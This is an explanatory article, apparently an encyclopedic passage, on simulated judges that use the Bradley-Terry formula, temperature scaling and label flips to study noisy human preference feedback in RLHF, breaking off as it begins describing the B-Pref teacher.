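# Bradley-Terry Simulated Judges: Using Temperature and Label Flips to Study Imperfect Human Feedback

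## What a simulated judge is and why researchers use one

A simulated judge is a program that takes the place of a human annotator and picks the better of two answers by consulting a known score for each. This score, called the gold reward, is set in advance, and the experiment treats it as the answer's true quality. Researchers use simulated judges to study how mistakes in human feedback affect the AI systems trained on it. They deliberately make the judge unreliable, train a system on its choices, and measure how much worse the system turns out. Many simulated judges turn gold rewards into choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that long predates language models.

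### How preference labels train a model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, but people can usually say which of two summaries they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. They then sample two answers to each prompt, ask human labelers which is better, and train a second network on the labels. This network, called the proxy reward model, can score any answer, so it stands in for the labelers from then on. In the last phase, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the proxy. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started, since the proxy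 is accurate only on answers like the ones it was trained on.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as that answer's reward, and raises the preferred answer's reward relative to the rejected one's.

Preference labels in real datasets come with no check on whether they are right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, so two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident but wrong answer. When two labels conflict, a researcher often can't tell which one is wrong, or whether either is.

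### The Bradley-Terry formula

Take the gold reward of answer A and subtract the gold reward of answer B. The result is the reward gap, Δ. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the judge prefers A:

P(A beats B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability. Suppose A has a gold reward of 3 and B has 2. The gap is 1, so the judge picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time, and picks the worse answer, B, the other 27%. At a gap of 0 it picks each answer half the time. It picks the better answer 88% of the time at a gap of 2 and 98% at a gap of 4. The judge therefore errs more often on pairs that are close in quality, which seems a reasonable first guess about people too.

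The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, this means that the rewards can be recovered from choices only up to an added constant. Adding 100 points to every answer's reward doesn't change the judge's behavior, but doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the chance that the judge picks the higher-reward answer from 73% to 88%. The judge's reliability therefore depends on the scale of the gold reward, and experimenters control that reliability by dividing the gap by a number called the temperature before the judge chooses.

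*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that produces the formula. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two values and then picks the answer with the larger total, so the randomness comes entirely from the biases. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution and is independent across comparisons. Under these assumptions, the 27% of labels that favor the lower-valued answer when the gap is 1 come from annotators whose biases outweighed that gap. Because the distribution is centered at zero, the biases favor neither answer on average, and collecting more labels averages out the errors. A systematic error, such as a shared taste for longer answers, violates this assumption.

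Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in the 1920s as a way of rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his own interest to taste testing, where there is no natural scale to measure on and tasters tire if they face many samples at once. One of the 1952 examples involved two judges and roast pork from hogs on three diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven of ten. When their choices are pooled, the diets are fairly close, with 8, 12 and 10 wins, which describes neither judge. Bradley attributed the effect in the data to the disagreement between them. An experiment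 with a single gold reward makes the same kind of simplification as pooling, because it gives each answer one score for everybody.

### Generating labels and fitting them

The pork tasters supplied the choices, and the statisticians estimated the scores from them. A simulated judge runs the model in the opposite direction, from scores to choices. The experimenter knows both gold rewards, computes σ(Δ), draws a random number between 0 and 1, and labels A as the winner if the number falls below σ(Δ). Papers use the name "Bradley-Terry" for both estimating scores and generating choices, so it helps to check which use the writer means.

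Training a proxy reward model works like the tasting problem, except that a neural network replaces the table of scores. For each pair, the network scores the labeled winner and the loser, and the training loss is −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the winner 1 point above the loser and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

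Labels generated with the Bradley-Terry formula follow it by construction, but researchers who fit the formula to labels are guessing that the labels came from such a process, and for human labels the guess can be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the formula a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful mainly because it gives a simple loss. Fang and colleagues point to circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. A simulated judge that uses one gold reward per answer never has circular preferences, whatever its temperature.

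Experimenters don't have to use the Bradley-Terry formula both to generate labels and to fit the proxy. *ABC-Align* (2026), for instance, generates its main synthetic labels with the rival Thurstone model, which adds bell-curve noise to the reward gap and picks whichever answer comes out ahead. The two models usually give very similar fits, according to Hamilton and colleagues. When Bradley-Terry is used for both steps, the proxy has exactly the right form for its data. Researchers can't count on that with people, so a method that does well in such a test may owe some of its success to the match. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses how long a judge takes to answer, includes a partial safeguard. Its synthetic tests draw labels from Bradley-Terry in one version and from a drift-diffusion model in another. The drift-diffusion model is a psychological account in which noisy evidence builds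 up until it triggers a choice.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a synthetic judge that made no random errors, but their reward model allowed for such errors. Their system learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots from comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. Some comparisons came from people and others from the synthetic judge, which consulted the task's real score. They fitted the reward with a Bradley-Terry model modified to assume a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. The probability of preferring the better clip is then 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, where Δ is the gap in fitted reward, and it never rises above 95%. They added this allowance because people slip at a constant rate, even on easy pairs, whereas errors in plain Bradley-Terry vanish as the gap grows. If the fitted reward puts one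 clip 10 points ahead and a single label contradicts it, the loss on that label is about 10 under plain Bradley-Terry but about 3 with the allowance, so one slip distorts the fit far less. The 10% is an assumption of the fitted model, so citing the paper as a precedent for a judge with 10% noise is a misreading.

### Why researchers replace the people

Researchers use simulated judges mainly because they know the true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from preferences, observe that nobody has access to a human's real reward function, so a system that learns from human labels can't be scored exactly. With a simulated judge, the experimenter can score the trained system using the same reward that produced the labels, and can also calculate the error rate, the share of labels that contradict the gold order.

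Cost is another reason to simulate judges, though it matters more for many experiments than for one. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human labels comparing very short clips took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against roughly $25 of computing for the same Atari run. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) generated 100,000 comparisons of written answers so they could fit curves to small differences between many trained language models. At Christiano's rate, that would be 100 hours of labeling, and reading two answers to a prompt surely takes longer than watching two clips.

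The third advantage is that an experimenter can rerun the same prompts, answers, network and random seed with only the judge changed. Sun and colleagues used reward models as their annotators and varied the annotation noise over six levels, across six language models, two datasets and several ways of pairing answers, for a total of more than 12,000 runs. Human labelers could not go through the same pairs at six specified levels of carelessness, or forget the earlier rounds before each new one.

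All three advantages depend on the judge's errors resembling human errors closely enough for the results to apply to human feedback, and rerunning the simulation can't show whether the resemblance is that close.

### The perfectly accurate judge

To measure what unreliable labels do, an experiment needs a judge that is never wrong. The perfectly accurate judge always picks the answer with the higher gold reward, however small the gap. The pair that gave 73% under the formula now gives 100%. Lee and colleagues call this judge the oracle and build five others from it, each with one alteration:

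- one draws its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula
- one has 10% of its labels flipped
- one refuses pairs in which both clips are poor
- one declares a tie when the two rewards are close
- one gives more weight to the end of a clip than to the start

Each simulated judge alters the oracle in only one way, so any drop in performance relative to the oracle has a single candidate cause. Lee and colleagues concede that each judge alone may not match a real person, and suggest combining them to do so.

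Papers use the word "oracle" differently, which can mislead readers. In *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025), the "simulated expert oracle" draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so some of them are wrong. "Perfectly accurate" is a clearer term for a judge that makes no errors.

Accurate labels do not guarantee a good result, so researchers have to run and measure the error-free baseline like any other condition. The proxy may have been trained on too few pairs, or its network may be too small. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on labels that always followed the gold order, and the gold reward still fell once they optimized too hard against the proxy, an effect called overoptimization. If researchers report results only for noisy judges, they may attribute some of the damage to label errors when it comes from the rest of the pipeline.

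Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with perfectly accurate synthetic ones. On most of the seven Atari games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On the simulated robots, it ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient. Human error may explain some of the shortfall, but the researchers also suspected inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which they worked. Each human result also came from a single run, while the synthetic results were averages of three or five.

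Human labels led to better training than simulated labels on two tasks. In one, contractors had instructions to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright. In the other, the driving game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which the score did not capture well. Some of these labels would count as errors when measured against the gold reward, even though they improved training. An experiment that defines every departure from the gold reward as a mistake can't produce this result.

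### Where the gold reward comes from

In games and robot tasks, the gold reward comes with the task, as the score or a function of distance and speed. Written answers have no built-in reward, so the experimenter has to supply one. For one of their tests, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to rate continuations of movie reviews. The simulated judge always chose the continuation that the classifier rated more positive, so it was again perfectly accurate. The classifier then served as the true reward for comparing training methods.

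Gao and colleagues generalized the approach. Their gold model, whose scores they treated as the truth, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier instruction-following work. Their proxies were smaller, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They had also tried sampling the labels at random instead of always favoring the response with the higher score, but a footnote reports only that the results were noisier. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual reason for making the gold model much larger than the proxy: real human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and the size difference imitates this.

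A simulated judge is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Gao's gold model is a network trained to predict human choices, and it makes mistakes. It also shares the GPT-3 architecture with the proxies trained to copy it, so it may well be easier for them to learn than a person's judgments. A gold model can be wrong about people and still be useful for studying label errors, as long as it stays fixed and the experimenter can query it at will. But the choice of gold model affects how hard the learning problem is. In *ABC-Align*, the gold reward is a weighted sum of 20 random features, simple enough that a linear proxy could in principle recover it exactly.

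## Setting the judge's temperature

When the judge divides the reward gap by a temperature T, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(Δ/T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

At T = 1, this is the plain Bradley-Terry formula. The table gives the judge's chance of picking the better answer for two gap sizes.

| Temperature | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 88% | over 99.9% |
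| 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 2 | 62% | 88% |
| 4 | 56% | 73% |
| 10 | 52% | 60% |

As T approaches 0, Δ/T grows without limit for any nonzero gap, and the judge becomes perfectly accurate. A program can't divide by zero, so experimenters have to code the judge at T = 0 as a separate rule. As T grows, Δ/T shrinks towards 0 and every choice approaches a coin toss. However high the temperature, the judge never picks the worse answer more often than the better one.

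Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair that the judge labels correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 but only 75% of the time at T = 2. The odds of a correct label are exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the size of the gap. Doubling T halves the exponent, which takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. By the same rule, a pair labeled correctly 99% of the time falls to 91%, and one at 60% falls to 55%, so pairs that start near 90% lose the most accuracy.

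Small changes in temperature have little effect. The same paper tested a method for correcting a faulty reward function in a small gridworld. Raising T from 1.0 to 1.1 left the method's performance unchanged, while doubling T made it worse. At T = 1.1 the judge still gets the 90% pair right 88% of the time, so the smaller increase hardly changed its behavior.

### Where the formula comes from

In Sun and colleagues' setup, an annotator adds an error to each answer's value and picks the answer with the larger total. Economists call this a random utility model. They assumed that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, but the formula can also be derived from the distribution of the error on each answer.

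Bradley-Terry results when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. For an error with scale T, the chance that it falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/T)). *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses a trick that makes the derivation short, and with a temperature added it runs as follows:

1. Write the perceived value of an answer as V = r + error, where r is its gold reward.
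2. Define W = exp(−V/T). A larger V gives a smaller W, so picking the larger V is the same as picking the smaller W.
3. Gumbel errors give W an exponential distribution with rate exp(r/T). This is the distribution of waiting times for an event that is equally likely at every moment.
4. When two such events race, the chance that A's comes first is A's rate divided by the sum of the rates: exp(r_A/T) / (exp(r_A/T) + exp(r_B/T)).
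5. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A/T) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)), which is σ(Δ/T).

The temperature is therefore the size of the judge's error on each answer. Errors at T = 2 are twice as large as at T = 1. One can also add a single error to the gap instead of a separate error to each answer. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes, the difference between two independent Gumbel errors of the same scale is a logistic error of that scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same curve from a logistic error on the gap, with plain Bradley-Terry as the case where the scale is 1.

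Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone model instead. If the error on each answer has a standard deviation of δ, the error on the gap has a standard deviation of √2·δ, and the judge prefers A with probability Φ(Δ/(√2·δ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) compares this judge with the Bradley-Terry one, using a normal error of standard deviation 1 on the gap. It finds almost identical probability curves when the logistic formula multiplies the gap by 1.8. A multiplier of 1.70 fits slightly better, keeping the curves within one percentage point of each other at every gap. A Bradley-Terry judge at temperature T therefore behaves much like a judge whose error on the gap is normal with a standard deviation of 1.70·T.

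The Bradley-Terry judge and its normal counterpart differ on very easy pairs. When the gap between the two answers is 6.8 times the temperature, the Bradley-Terry judge still picks the worse answer about once in 900 comparisons, while the normal judge does so about once in 30,000. This difference will rarely matter in an experiment with a few thousand labels.

There is apparently no principled reason to prefer Gumbel errors when a judge compares two answers at a time. The usual argument for them, which Pitis (2026) reviews in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, rests on a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on what else is on offer. John Yellott showed in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent errors drawn from one distribution, only Gumbel errors satisfy this condition. With two options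 nothing else is on offer, so any curve that depends only on the gap and rises with it satisfies the condition, and experimenters use the logistic curve by convention. Choosing Gumbel errors for a judge that picks the best of several answers is a stronger assumption, and sometimes a bad one. Pitis gives an example with eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined 91% of the choices and the one different answer 9%.

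### What this assumes about people

The formula leaves out systematic error, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also points out. Raising the temperature therefore makes the simulated judge's choices more random but does not bias them toward long answers or flattery.

Under the formula, the errors on the two answers are also independent, which is hard to believe when the answers overlap. Someone comparing two drafts that differ in a single sentence will probably misjudge the shared text the same way both times, and those errors cancel. The formula leaves out this cancellation, so it may make the simulated judge less accurate than a real reader would be. Louis Thurstone's original 1927 law of comparative judgment allowed the two errors to be correlated and to have different spreads, but the version in common use allows neither. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling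 with Anchor Guidance* (2026) restores unequal spreads, using a normally distributed error whose spread depends on the prompt and the answer.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also gives two readings of the random term. It may describe one person who can answer differently when asked about the same pair again, or a population of people with different but fixed tastes, where the probability is the share who would choose A. With one label per pair, the two readings produce the same data. The data can differ when an experimenter asks the same judge about a pair twice, because the judge's label can change only under the first reading.

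### Temperature and the scale of the rewards

A temperature is meaningful only relative to the scale of the gold rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes every gap Δ ten times larger, so multiplying T by 10 as well leaves Δ/T unchanged. Every choice then keeps the same probability, and the same random numbers produce the same labels. For example, a judge with T = 1 on rewards that run from 0 to 5 behaves identically to one with T = 10 on the same rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 50.

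This matters most to researchers who try to infer both the rewards and the temperature from observed choices. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like an erratic player in a high-stakes one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can estimate the coefficient for a human labeler without a reward function of known scale. Pitis calls any claim about the "right" temperature vacuous until the reward's scale is fixed.

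Experimenters with a simulated judge avoid the estimation problem because they know the gold reward, but they face the same issue when they compare papers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and sampled labels from σ(Δ) without a temperature term, which is equivalent to T = 1. Of its 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from those of a perfectly accurate judge. With another gold model and another set of answers, T = 1 can mean an error rate close to 20%, so a reader can't tell from the temperature alone which of two papers had the worse judge.

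The theory in the same paper has the same structure. Aouad and colleagues study an idealized setting with normally distributed gold rewards, and prove bounds on how much gold reward a language model can gain from a given number of comparisons. The upper bound is the same with and without noise. The lower bound has a constant factor that depends on the noise only through the ratio of the temperature to the spread of the gold rewards.

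Several conventions remove the ambiguity. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, so the temperature is always relative to the full range. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of several scores and requires the weights to add up to 1. Neither convention quite suits a neural gold model, because its output has no natural best and worst values, and the highest and lowest scores in a sample may be outliers. Dividing every gap by the standard deviation of the gaps is more robust. Reporting the error rate is better still, because it has the same meaning on every scale.

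### Calibrating to an error rate

Most experimenters want a judge with a chosen error rate, such as 25%, and have to search for the temperature that produces it. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model on human preferences. They then sampled 1,000 examples from the training set and raised the temperature in steps of 0.01 until the judge reached the target error rate.

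| Target error rate | T for summaries | T for dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 15% | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| 35% | 2.50 | 1.54 |
| 40% | 3.90 | 2.45 |
| 45% | 8.0 | 4.95 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |

A judge that errs 25% of the time needs a temperature of 1.25 on summaries and 0.75 on dialogue. The summary judge needs a higher temperature for the same error rate because the gold model for summaries spreads its scores more widely. Gao, Alon and Metzler used the network's raw output for one particular token as the score, and training doesn't put that output on the same scale across tasks. Using 1.25 on dialogue would give an error rate of about 32%.

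Equal increases in error rate also require very unequal increases in temperature. On summaries, going from 5% to 10% takes an extra 0.2, while going from 40% to 45% takes an extra 4.1. Temperatures of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would put most of the judges between 35% and 45%, so the experiment would reveal little about low error rates. It's better to choose evenly spaced error rates and then find the temperature that produces each one. The last row only approximates a 50% error rate, because exactly 50% would require an infinite temperature.

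Someone repeating the procedure can make it more precise by calculating the expected error rate instead of drawing labels. A judge at temperature T gets a pair wrong with probability σ(−|Δ|/T), where |Δ| is the size of the gap, so the expected error rate is the average of this probability over the sampled pairs. If the experimenter draws 1,000 labels and counts mistakes instead, a true rate of 25% comes with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and a search that stops at the first temperature to hit the target tends to stop too early by chance. Averaging the probabilities cuts the standard error to around 0.4 points for normally distributed gaps. The average also rises smoothly with T, so bisection finds the right temperature in a few steps.

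The calibration pairs should come from the same source as the pairs that the judge will label. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments, a fine-tuned language model generated eight answers per prompt, which were grouped at random into four pairs for the judges to label. Answers from a single model are often close in quality, whereas a dataset that pairs answers from strong and weak models has wider gaps. A temperature set on the wide gaps would produce more errors than intended on the narrow ones. The error rate can also rise within an experiment that collects new comparisons as the language model improves, if T stays fixed while the answers become more alike. An experimenter can either let this happen, reasoning that people also find close pairs harder, or recalibrate at each round to hold the error rate steady. Either way, the error rate of the final labels is worth reporting next to the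 temperature.

### Estimating the temperature without a search

If the gaps are roughly normal, a short formula replaces the search. It is original arithmetic rather than a result from Gao, Alon and Metzler's paper, though their table provides a good test of it. Let s be the standard deviation of the gaps across pairs, with an average gap of zero (as there will be if the order of the two answers is random). Then

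error rate ≈ arctan(1.70·T/s) / π

with the arctangent in radians. To see why, replace the judge's logistic error with the matching normal error, whose standard deviation is 1.70·T. Measure the gap in units of s and the error in units of 1.70·T, and plot each pair as a point, with the gap across and the error up. The cloud of points is then equally dense in every direction from the center. The judge gets a pair wrong when the error has the opposite sign to the gap and is larger than it. These points fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(1.70·T/s) at the center. The share of points in the two wedges is twice that angle divided by the full circle, 2π, which gives the formula.

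The only unknown for Gao, Alon and Metzler's tasks is s. Setting s to 2.1 reproduces the summary column, with temperatures of 0.4, 1.25 and 3.9 giving 10%, 25% and 40%. The other rows are within half a percentage point of their targets. For dialogue, setting s to 1.25 brings every row within one point. The dialogue fit is looser because low temperatures imply an s of about 1.15 and high ones an s of about 1.35, which suggests that the dialogue gaps include more near-ties and more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

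Turned around, the formula gives a starting temperature for any target:

T ≈ s · tan(π · error rate) / 1.70

If the gaps in a new dataset have a standard deviation s of 5 and the experimenter wants an error rate of 30%, T should be about 4.0, since the tangent of 0.3π is 1.376. For a target of 25%, the tangent is 1 and T is s/1.70. For the labels of Aouad and colleagues, an error rate of 33.6% at T = 1 implies that the gaps have a standard deviation slightly under 1. The formula is accurate enough for planning, but there is no reason to skip the exact calibration once a few hundred scored pairs are available.

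Gao, Alon and Metzler also calibrated a judge with normal errors, but its published settings don't match their description. Their text defines δ as the standard deviation of the error on each answer. The error on the gap between two answers would then have a standard deviation of √2 times δ, so δ should be about 1.2 times the Bradley-Terry temperature at the same error rate. The listed values are close to 1.7 times the temperature at every listed error rate up to 45%. For summaries at a 25% error rate, δ is 2.15 and the temperature is 1.25. These values fit if δ is the standard deviation of the error on the gap. Anyone who adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 2.15 to each answer, as the text describes, should expect an error rate near 31% instead of 25%.

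### Drawing the labels once or at every pass

The formula gives a probability, and the experimenter has to decide when to sample a label from it. Most human datasets contain one label per pair, and a wrong label stays wrong each time training revisits the pair. Drawing each label once and storing it simulates this most closely. Aouad and colleagues did this, and trained a noisy and a noiseless version of each proxy from the same starting network, with the comparisons in the same order, so that only the labels differed.

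The alternative is to draw a new label from the judge on every pass through the data, which changes the experiment considerably. Take a pair that the judge gets right 75% of the time. With a stored label, one such pair in four is wrong for the whole of training. With fresh labels over nine passes, the majority of the nine is right 95% of the time. This is in effect the same as having nine annotators label each pair, so a study of bad labels done this way will underestimate the harm they do when each pair has a single label. Redrawing makes sense if the question is about repeated labeling, but it's a bad match for a population of annotators who each answer consistently and differ from one another, unless each pass is supposed to go to a new person. When a proxy trains for a single pass, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the network sees each label only once, so the two methods are equivalent.

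With stored labels, results depend partly on which pairs happened to be mislabelled. Generating several label sets with different random seeds shows how large this effect is. To reduce it when comparing temperatures, the experimenter can save the random number that decides each pair's label and reuse it at every temperature. As T rises, σ(Δ/T) moves steadily towards one half, so a label that is wrong at one temperature stays wrong at every higher one. Any difference between the trained models then comes from the mistakes added at the higher temperature.

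### One temperature or one per prompt

With a single temperature, the same gap in gold reward gives the same preference probability on every prompt. This may not be what the experimenter wants, because the spread of gold rewards can vary a lot between prompts. The gaps are wide on an arithmetic question, where some answers are right and others wrong, but eight replies to a request for a birthday message may all score about the same.

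If the gaps for two prompts have standard deviations of 4 and 1, the formula above gives a judge at T = 1 an error rate of about 13% on the first prompt and 33% on the second, for an average of 23%. Dividing each prompt's gaps by their standard deviation and setting T to 0.52 makes the error rate 23% on both. The number of bad labels is the same either way. Without rescaling, they are concentrated where the answers are similar and a wrong choice loses little gold reward. Rescaling moves some of them to prompts where a wrong choice loses a lot.

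Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the general case, in which each prompt has its own temperature. The error on each answer is a Gumbel variable multiplied by a noise scale q that depends on the prompt, so the judge chooses A with probability σ(Δ/q). They let q vary because some tasks are less clearly specified than others, and people are less sure of their preferences on those. Reward scale and temperature are then confounded separately for each prompt, since multiplying a prompt's rewards and its noise scale by the same number changes none of the choice probabilities.

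The experimenter can choose any q for a simulated judge, but recovering q from labels is much harder because most prompts in a typical preference dataset have only one pair of answers. Khorasani and colleagues fit one network that predicts the scale from features of the prompt. They limit its output to between 0.5 and 2, so the noisiest prompt can have at most four times the temperature of the least noisy one. They warn that the fitted scale may reflect errors in their preliminary models as well as the annotators' uncertainty.

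Either default assumes something about human annotators. Keeping one T assumes that people's errors are the same size on every prompt. Rescaling completely assumes that people adjust to the range of answers they see and are equally good at telling the best from the worst on every prompt. Human annotators are probably somewhere in between, and finding out where takes repeated human labels on the same pairs. Until someone has those labels, an experiment that reports results under both settings is more convincing than one that picks a setting without saying so.

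### Notation

Papers use notation inconsistently, especially β. In the RLHF survey, β is the rationality constant, 1/T, which multiplies the reward, so a larger β means fewer mistakes. *A-IPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of DPO, divides the reward gap by β, so β is the temperature and a larger β means more mistakes. Aouad and colleagues use both conventions in one paper: β divides the gap in their judge formula, and a few pages later it is an inverse temperature in a formula for adjusting the language model. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, use β for the Bradley-Terry scores of the language models they rank.

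DPO also has a β, which is the weight on the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It converts changes in log-probability into units of reward and is unrelated to how careful the judge was. It causes more confusion because it sits where a rationality constant would go, inside a σ in the training loss, multiplying the difference between two changes in log-probability. Pitis writes the same penalty weight as 1/β, so his β falls as DPO's rises.

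The language model that writes the answers has its own sampling temperature, separate from the judge's temperature. The model divides its raw score for each possible next token by this number before picking one, which controls how varied the answers are. Sampling temperature can affect the judge's error rate indirectly, since more varied answers tend to have wider gaps.

| Symbol | Used by | What it does | Effect of a larger value |
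|---|---|---|---|
| γ | Gao, Alon and Metzler | divides the reward gap | more label errors |
| β | *A-IPO*; Aouad and colleagues, for the judge | divides the reward gap | more label errors |
| β | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*; *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* | multiplies the reward | fewer label errors |
| α | *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* | multiplies the utility | fewer choice errors |
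| β | Rafailov and colleagues, for DPO | weights the penalty for drift | model stays closer to its starting point |
| β with a subscript | Sargent and colleagues | scores one language model | that model wins more often |

Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments use three of these settings at once: a γ from 0.11 to 100 for the judge, a DPO β of 0.5 in the main runs, and a sampling temperature of 0.7 for the answers. When a paper doesn't make clear whether its letter is a temperature or an inverse temperature, the quickest check is to imagine a very large value. If the labels become random, with either answer equally likely to win, the letter is a temperature. If they become perfect, it is an inverse temperature.

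## Choosing which labels to flip

Raising the temperature makes more labels wrong, mostly on pairs that are close in quality. An experimenter who wants errors on other pairs can have the judge label the pairs first and then flip some of the labels.

### Uniform flips

The simplest rule reverses every label with the same probability, the flip rate ε. Suppose the judge prefers A with probability P. The final label can favor A in two ways. Either the judge picks A and no flip follows, with probability P(1 − ε), or the judge picks B and a flip follows, with probability (1 − P)ε. Adding the two gives

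P′ = P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If P is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, P′ is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. When A is the better answer, accuracy drops by 8 percentage points instead of 10, because one flip in ten corrects a wrong label.

The same formula applies to the error rate of a whole dataset. If a judge errs on 20% of labels, a 10% flip rate raises its error rate to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 26%. The flip rate ε needed to raise an error rate from e to a higher target is (target − e) / (1 − 2e), so getting from 20% to 30% takes a flip rate of about 17%.

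Some experimenters replace labels with coin tosses instead of reversing them. A coin toss matches the original label half the time, so replacing 10% of labels is the same as flipping 5%. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers this way in their reward model, and setting ε to 0.05 reproduces their formula.

P′ stays between ε and 1 − ε, however certain the judge is. At a flip rate of 50%, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong. Above 50%, an otherwise accurate judge is wrong more often than right, which can't happen by changing the temperature alone.

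### Temperature and flips, pair by pair

The table shows the chance of a correct label for three judges: one that is perfect except that 10% of its labels are flipped, one with a temperature of 1 and no flips, and one with a temperature of 1 and 10% flips.

| Reward gap | 10% flips only | T = 1 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 52.5% | 52% |
| 1 | 90% | 73% | 68% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% | 80% |
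| 4 | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | over 99.9% | 90% |

The first two judges are equally accurate at a gap of about 2.2. The T = 1 judge is less accurate than the judge with flipped labels at smaller gaps and more accurate at larger ones.

Uniform flips imitate slips of attention that can happen on any pair, however obvious, such as clicking the wrong button or forgetting which answer was on the left. Temperature imitates difficulty in telling close answers apart. Real annotators presumably make both kinds of error, and the last column could be used to set both parameters. The error rate settles at ε on the pairs with the widest gaps, so one can estimate the flip rate ε from mistakes on obvious pairs, then estimate T from mistakes on closer ones.

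*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that tests both kinds of judge, draws the same contrast and adds that uniform flips produce labels no reward function can explain. This holds for how often each answer wins, but not for any single label, since the Bradley-Terry formula gives every outcome some probability. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. The perfect judge with 10% flips prefers the better answer 90% of the time in all three pairings. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply, so 9 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C imply 81 to 1 for A over C, or 98.8%, and no set of scores gives 90% for all three.

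### The B-Pref teacher

The five faulty judges that Lee and colleagues built from the oracle in 2021 are all settings of one program, the B-Pref teacher. The teacher compares two short clips of a robot, and a clip's gold reward is the sum of the rewards at its time steps. The program goes through the following steps:

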